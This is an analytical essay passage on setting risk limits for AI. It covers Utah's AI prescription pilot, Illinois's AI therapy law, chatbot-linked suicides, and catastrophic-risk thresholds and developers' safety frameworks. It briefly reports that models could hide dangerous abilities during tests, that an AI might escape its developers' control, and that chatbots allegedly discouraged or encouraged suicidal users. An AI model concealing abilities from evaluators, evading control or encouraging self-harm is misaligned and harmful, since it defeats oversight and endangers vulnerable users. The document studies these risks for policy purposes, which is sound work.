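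Sampling can also be slow to reveal a fault. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are dangerous. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one dangerous prescription in the first month and a 79% chance of including one within three months. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that under such plans human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But having a physician check every prescription forever would remove much of the saving that makes the service cheap. It is better to keep full review only for the medicines that can do the most harm.

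The results of Doctronic's pilot, which began in January 2026, are difficult to interpret. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the pilot received 2,317 requests by the end of September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 cases, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. To judge whether 13 is a lot, the state would need to know how often reviewers would object to renewals by other physicians.

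Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April it asked for the pilot to be suspended. According to TechTarget, the board argued that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making", for instance to spot side effects or new drug interactions. Researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic say that public documents don't show that the AI can see laboratory results, although some of the medicines require blood tests.

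These objections are strong when the patient would otherwise have had a check-up, but weaker when the patient would have run out of blood pressure pills. In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in the first three months, when physicians still approved every request. It also said that the state had no robust evidence of benefit.

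### Illinois restricts AI therapy

Illinois took a much stricter approach to mental health. A law signed in August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions by itself, conducting therapy with patients or drawing up treatment plans without a professional's review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight*. Therapists can still use AI for tasks such as appointment reminders. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000.

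The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* is to protect people from unqualified providers while respecting access to "community-based and faith-based mental health support". A troubled person can therefore still turn to a priest or a support group with no clinical licence. The law still holds AI to an existing rule for humans in one respect, because an unlicensed person may not sell psychotherapy in Illinois either. The state's professional regulator also made an argument unrelated to safety, that the law would protect therapists' jobs.

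The law's effect on harm depends on what people do instead. Suppose that out of 100 people, 10 would get worse with an AI therapy program, 5 with a therapist, 14 with a general chatbot and 12 with no help. If a ban on the program leads 10 of its 100 users to a therapist, 50 to a general chatbot and 40 to no help, about 12 will get worse instead of 10. If it leads 50 to a therapist, 25 to a general chatbot and 25 to no help, 9 will get worse.

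Some evidence suggests that AI therapy can be better than waiting. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders access to a therapy chatbot for four weeks, while the others waited. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group, whose depression scores fell by 51% on average. However, the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in. People who know they are on a waiting list may also improve less than they otherwise would. The trial is a reason to allow supervised programs, which Illinois could do without permitting unsupervised ones.

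The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, but none for mental health, according to the legal news site Mondaq. That month, the agency's advisers met to discuss generative AI products for treating psychiatric conditions. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools. The agency's background paper for the meeting proposed no change in policy and was neither draft nor final guidance.

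The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by its intended use. A company that offers a chatbot as a treatment for depression must submit evidence to the FDA, while a company with a general chatbot may not have to, even if far more depressed people use it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has also signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's prescription renewal pilot.

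### Deaths linked to chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Other families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters.

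Transcripts can be good evidence that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, but counting such deaths cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on them. About 97,000 would still die if it lowered everyone's risk by 10%, and about 119,000 would die if it raised that risk by 10%.

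Lawyers and reporters could find many disturbing transcripts whether chatbots increase suicides overall, reduce them or have no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Someone who decides to live after such a conversation rarely becomes a news story. A small number of known deaths linked to chatbots is not reassuring either, because investigators often don't check whether a person who died had been using one.

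Comparing chatbot users with other people would not show whether the chatbot helps. People who are already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so its users could have a higher death rate even if it helped them.

A randomised comparison would avoid this problem. A company could give a new safeguard to half of its users first and to the rest a year later. If 10 in 100,000 people would otherwise die by suicide each year, the company would need about 3.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. It would also need to link their accounts to death records, which raises serious privacy problems. Suicide attempts are much more common. If 0.6% of people attempt suicide in a year, roughly the share among American adults, about 59,000 people in each group would be enough.

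Such an experiment would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of the whole chatbot. To estimate the chatbot's overall effect, researchers could study what happens when a group loses access. For example, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. But many teenagers may have switched to another chatbot, so researchers would need to know what they did instead.

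Many critics think a company should not be allowed to wait for this evidence. In their complaint, the Raines call their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". On this view, a company that knows its chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users must stop it from doing so, even if the chatbot helps more people than it harms.

This is a good argument for fixing known faults, but not for banning chatbots regardless of their overall effect. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A company that knows this should fix the fault or limit such conversations, however many people the chatbot has helped. A ban would also take the chatbot away from those people, so regulators considering one need to ask what its users would do instead.

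An obvious safeguard can do harm. If a chatbot ends every conversation in which someone mentions suicide, it cannot go on to encourage suicide, but it may cut off someone who has told nobody else. A good counsellor would keep talking while trying to connect the person with help. Companies can build chatbots to do the same, then test whether more users get that help.

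## What limit suits catastrophic risks from AI, which have no older hazard to match?

An AI system's harm can be compared with the record of the drivers, doctors or dispatchers it would replace, but the worst harms people fear from AI have no such record. A terrorist group might use a model to develop a biological weapon, or an AI system might escape its developers' control and pursue goals nobody gave it. A driverless car's crashes happen instead of a human driver's, while an attack that AI makes possible adds to the attacks that would happen anyway. A regulator therefore cannot limit these risks by asking whether AI does less harm than whatever it replaces.

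### No accidents to learn from

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but the record is too short to show that the risk is low. If the annual chance of a catastrophe had been constant since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, four years without one would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below 53% a year. The chance has probably changed, because models have become far more capable.

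Aircraft and reactors became safer partly because engineers studied accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this approach may not work for AI. Some harms could be global or irreversible, so there might be no chance to apply what was learned. Models may also gain dangerous abilities before anyone has built adequate safeguards, and could hide those abilities during tests.

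Biological attacks happened before AI, so analysts can try to estimate how often they would happen without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a way to do this using historical rates, case studies and expert judgement. The analyst estimates each step of an attack without AI, then estimates how much AI would change it. But there is little history to draw on. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and no terrorist has ever killed thousands of people with a biological weapon. The method has no baseline for loss of control over AI.

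### Marginal risk and its baselines

Many developers therefore ask how much risk a new model adds, which they call its marginal risk. The answer depends on the baseline they compare the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including the tools available in a past year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

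Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 10 in a million before modern AI and will be 20 in a million once a company releases its new model.

| Baseline | Chance at the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available before modern AI | 10 in a million | 10 in a million (100%) |
| The world after the company's previous model | 16 in a million | 4 in a million (25%) |
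| The world with the best rival model | 19 in a million | 1 in a million (5%) |

Depending on the baseline, a company could truthfully report that its model doubled the risk or raised it by 5%. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

Percentages can mislead even when the baseline is clear. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. One recent estimate puts the world's losses from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so a model that raised them by only 1% would add about $5 billion a year.

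The argument for using marginal risk is that refusing people something they can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If such a model only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily, releasing it adds minimal risk. Strict safeguards on it would mostly inconvenience honest users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses to answer.

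How much harm a company's safeguards prevent depends on whether the people who would misuse its model already have an unguarded one. Suppose 100 people each want to carry out an attack. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding alone and a 1 in 100 chance with an unguarded model. One company already offers such a model, and a second is considering removing its safeguards, which would make unguarded help available to those of the 100 who don't already have it.

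- If 90 of the 100 already use the first company's model, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.91 to 1, or by about 10%.
- If only 20 use it, the number rises from 0.28 to 1, so it more than triples.

Williams and colleagues give reasons to expect a situation closer to the second case than companies might assume. Attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, or may struggle to run it. They may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

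Other risks grow with every careless developer. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. The risk of loss of control grows in the same way. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI companies to laboratories that experiment on dangerous viruses. In its hypothetical example, one laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which comes to about 11% over a year. A second laboratory just as careless would raise the total to about 21%. It would add almost as much risk as the first, so it could not use the first one's existence as an excuse.

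Marginal risk is a reasonable way to measure misuse when the same people can already get the same help elsewhere, but it is a weak justification for adding another independent source of danger.

### How small increases add up

If the baseline moves with each release, a large increase in risk can go unnoticed. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each adds 5% to the risk left by the last. The risk ends up about 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no developer reported an increase of more than 5%. If five companies each release ten models in this way, the risk becomes about 11.5 times what it was, so a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 would grow to about 1 in 8,700.

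*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing AI models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in the total risk from AI, and rejects the practice for successive open-weight releases in particular. American regulators made a similar mistake possible with hip implants when they cleared each one by comparing it with an earlier implant.

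Keeping the baseline fixed prevents this. A limit of 20% above the original risk would stop the fourth model in the series. But a fixed baseline could also block models when doing so would achieve almost nothing. By 2030, a weak model could exceed the limit when compared with the tools of 2023, even if anyone could download something much stronger.

Developers could report both the increase in risk since a fixed date and the increase over the risk from what is already available. The first shows how dangerous the situation has become, and the second shows how much one company's restraint would help. If the first is too high and the second is low, the company's own safeguards cannot solve the problem, and governments need to act on all developers at once. Alaga and Chen similarly want developers to state their baseline and to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

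### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several companies take competitors' actions into account in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Williams and colleagues found such provisions, explicit or implied, at six of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

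OpenAI's clause, introduced in April 2025, lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August, so the clause may change.

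According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In 2024 it added that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

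The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the company's promises depend on competitors. The promises to delay apply only to models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
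|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over all its rivals | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All the relevant rivals have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

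The table has no row for a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where a promise to delay would require the greatest sacrifice. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. One careless competitor can therefore release Anthropic from its commitment to delay.

The policy does make it harder to use this reasoning without scrutiny. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the trust that helps choose the board's members. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits its models bring and what it has done to encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company's own share of the total is small.

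Meta's 2025 framework has a different weakness. A model reaches its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would reach the threshold, because the catastrophe could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues compare such reasoning to five asbestos mines that employ the same worker, when exposure at any two would be enough to kill him. Each mine's owner could argue that he would have died anyway, but some courts would hold all five owners liable.

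Applying these clauses also requires information that companies often lack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not yet tell whether the model had passed a threshold. It would know even less about a competitor's model and safeguards, and it would have a commercial reason to assume that the model was dangerous and the safeguards were weak.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses comparison more safely. Companies can sign the code to help show compliance with the AI Act. They can skip some steps, such as evaluation by outside experts, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant ability tests, and the company must know the reference model well. The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, so a rival's reckless release does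 not lower the standard. But in another case of grandfathering, models already on the market when the EU published the code can serve as references without that assessment.

The code's rules on theft are more lenient. A company does not need to meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

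Shared limits would remove the need for most of these clauses. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before building AI above an agreed level of ability. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It has not proposed an exact level or explained how a developer would pass the check.

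### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A limit can apply to what a model can do or to how much harm it is likely to cause. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

OpenAI used a capability threshold in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and it needed stronger safeguards. The classification does not measure how likely a disastrous attack had become, either before or after OpenAI added the safeguards.

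Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's abilities are a source of risk rather than a measure of it. The same model is more dangerous if criminals can download it than if a few hospitals use it under supervision. But companies can test abilities directly, while any estimate of the chance of a catastrophe involves a lot of guesswork.

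Koessler and colleagues suggest combining the two. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use a risk model to work out which AI abilities would push risk above that limit, and then base its decisions mainly on capability tests. If risk estimates became more reliable, they could play a more direct role. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators, not companies, should ultimately set the risk limits. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes categories of expected harm, with the required safeguards for each specified in advance.

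Most AI companies have not clearly defined how much risk they would tolerate, so they can raise their limits without anyone noticing. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

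In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to translate the companies' wordings into common limits. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds.

Suppose criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If a model available to the public through its developer's servers raises this to 1,200 attempts and a 3% success rate, the expected damage rises to $360 million, so the model adds $160 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the company releases the model. If the factor were a quarter for release to vetted customers and three for open weights,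 the added harm would be $40 million for vetted customers and $480 million for open weights. A limit of $100 million would allow only the release to vetted customers.

They found that a common limit for cyberattacks was possible in principle, though their calculations use illustrative guesses for attack volumes, success rates and release factors. The companies' wordings were hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's is based on the model's abilities and has no stated baseline. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds.

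Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number. Their method therefore works best where there is an older hazard to measure, such as the attacks criminals already make on computers every day, and fails where a fixed limit is most needed. For AI that speeds up AI research, they stopped using expected harm and based their threshold on the pace of progress.

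### What counts as a catastrophe in law

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The version of the New York bill that legislators first passed in 2025 set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

These definitions specify how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe but not how likely it is allowed to be, so they are only half of a risk threshold. A company with a 1 in 10 chance of causing such an event and one with a 1 in 10 million chance both have to describe how they manage the risk. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one.

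California law also defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than some companies do. Anthropic uses the term for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California law but might not count as one under Anthropic's policy.

California's law also contains a baseline. It does not count a model's answer as a contribution to catastrophe if the same information is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A company can therefore cite a textbook as an excuse but not a competitor's chatbot, so the baseline does not rise with each new model.

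### How low should the limit be?

Some people want a limit at least as strict as those for nuclear plants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that a technology that could end humanity should have to be much safer than a reactor, because a meltdown kills far fewer people. Existing rules can produce very different numbers, however:

- HSE's maximum risk for any member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow about a 1% chance of human extinction per century.
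- Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated from humanity's long survival that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. Under the American nuclear regulator's 0.1% rule, the limit would be a thousandth of that, or 1 in 87 million.
- HSE's limit for accidents that kill at least 50 people is one in 5,000 years. If it fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the extinction of 8.2 billion people could happen no more than once in 820 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe.

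The limits differ because the first rule protects each person separately, while the last also depends on how many people die together. None of these rules was written for extinction, and nobody could show that an advanced AI system met the two stricter limits.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of risk with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, denied that there was ever such a probability, because the calculations showed that the reaction was impossible. AI developers have no comparable calculation. They train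 models on data instead of designing each part, so they cannot derive from first principles what a model will never do.

### Counting the deaths AI might prevent

Other people think a very low limit ignores the largest existing hazard. About 62 million people die every year, most of them from diseases of old age that advanced AI might help to cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

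Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, but would live for another 1,400 on average if superintelligence went well and ended ageing. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Developing it would increase that person's life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, which is more than 40.

This compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. People could also develop it later, when they might know how to make it safer. Bostrom considers this option, and under many assumptions he favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

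A simple calculation shows how much the case for delay depends on whose lives count. Suppose that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if developers launched it today, and would otherwise end all deaths. The table shows how far a one-year delay would have to reduce that 20% to be worthwhile.

| Whose lives count | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An 85-year-old's | 8 |
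| Those of everyone alive today | 0.6 |
| A 20-year-old's | 0.08 |
| Those of everyone alive today and ten times as many future people | 0.06 |

The 85-year-old has roughly a 9% chance of dying during the year and so has good reason to hurry. But for everyone alive today taken together, waiting the year is better if it lowers the risk from 20% to 19%. Counting background deaths as the incumbent hazard therefore justifies rushing only if a year of safety work would achieve very little.

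Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Bostrom's 2026 argument mostly leaves them out, because it considers what is good for people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that if all possible future lives count equally, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, shows that the acceptable risk also depends on how much people value becoming richer. In one example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If each doubling of income adds equally to wellbeing, society should use AI for about 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction in return for incomes 55 times as high. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster, as many economists believe, society should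 stop after four or five years, with a risk of about 4%. The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way as extra money. For example, people who would take hardly any risk to become richer might take a substantial one to avoid dying of cancer.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger and whether less dangerous AI could find many of the same cures. If a specialised medical program could find most of them, delaying superintelligence would lead to far fewer than 62 million deaths a year. They also disagree about whether to count people who do not yet exist, and about who may take the risk. A company that builds superintelligence takes the risk for everyone, including the 20-year-old who would rather wait and who, unlike a patient offered surgery, cannot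 refuse.

Background mortality is a much weaker reason to accept the risk of misuse. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping to make biological weapons hardly delays a cancer cure, especially if vetted researchers can get access without it. Developers can therefore keep the risk of such attacks very low with few deaths from delayed cures, even if Bostrom is right about superintelligence.
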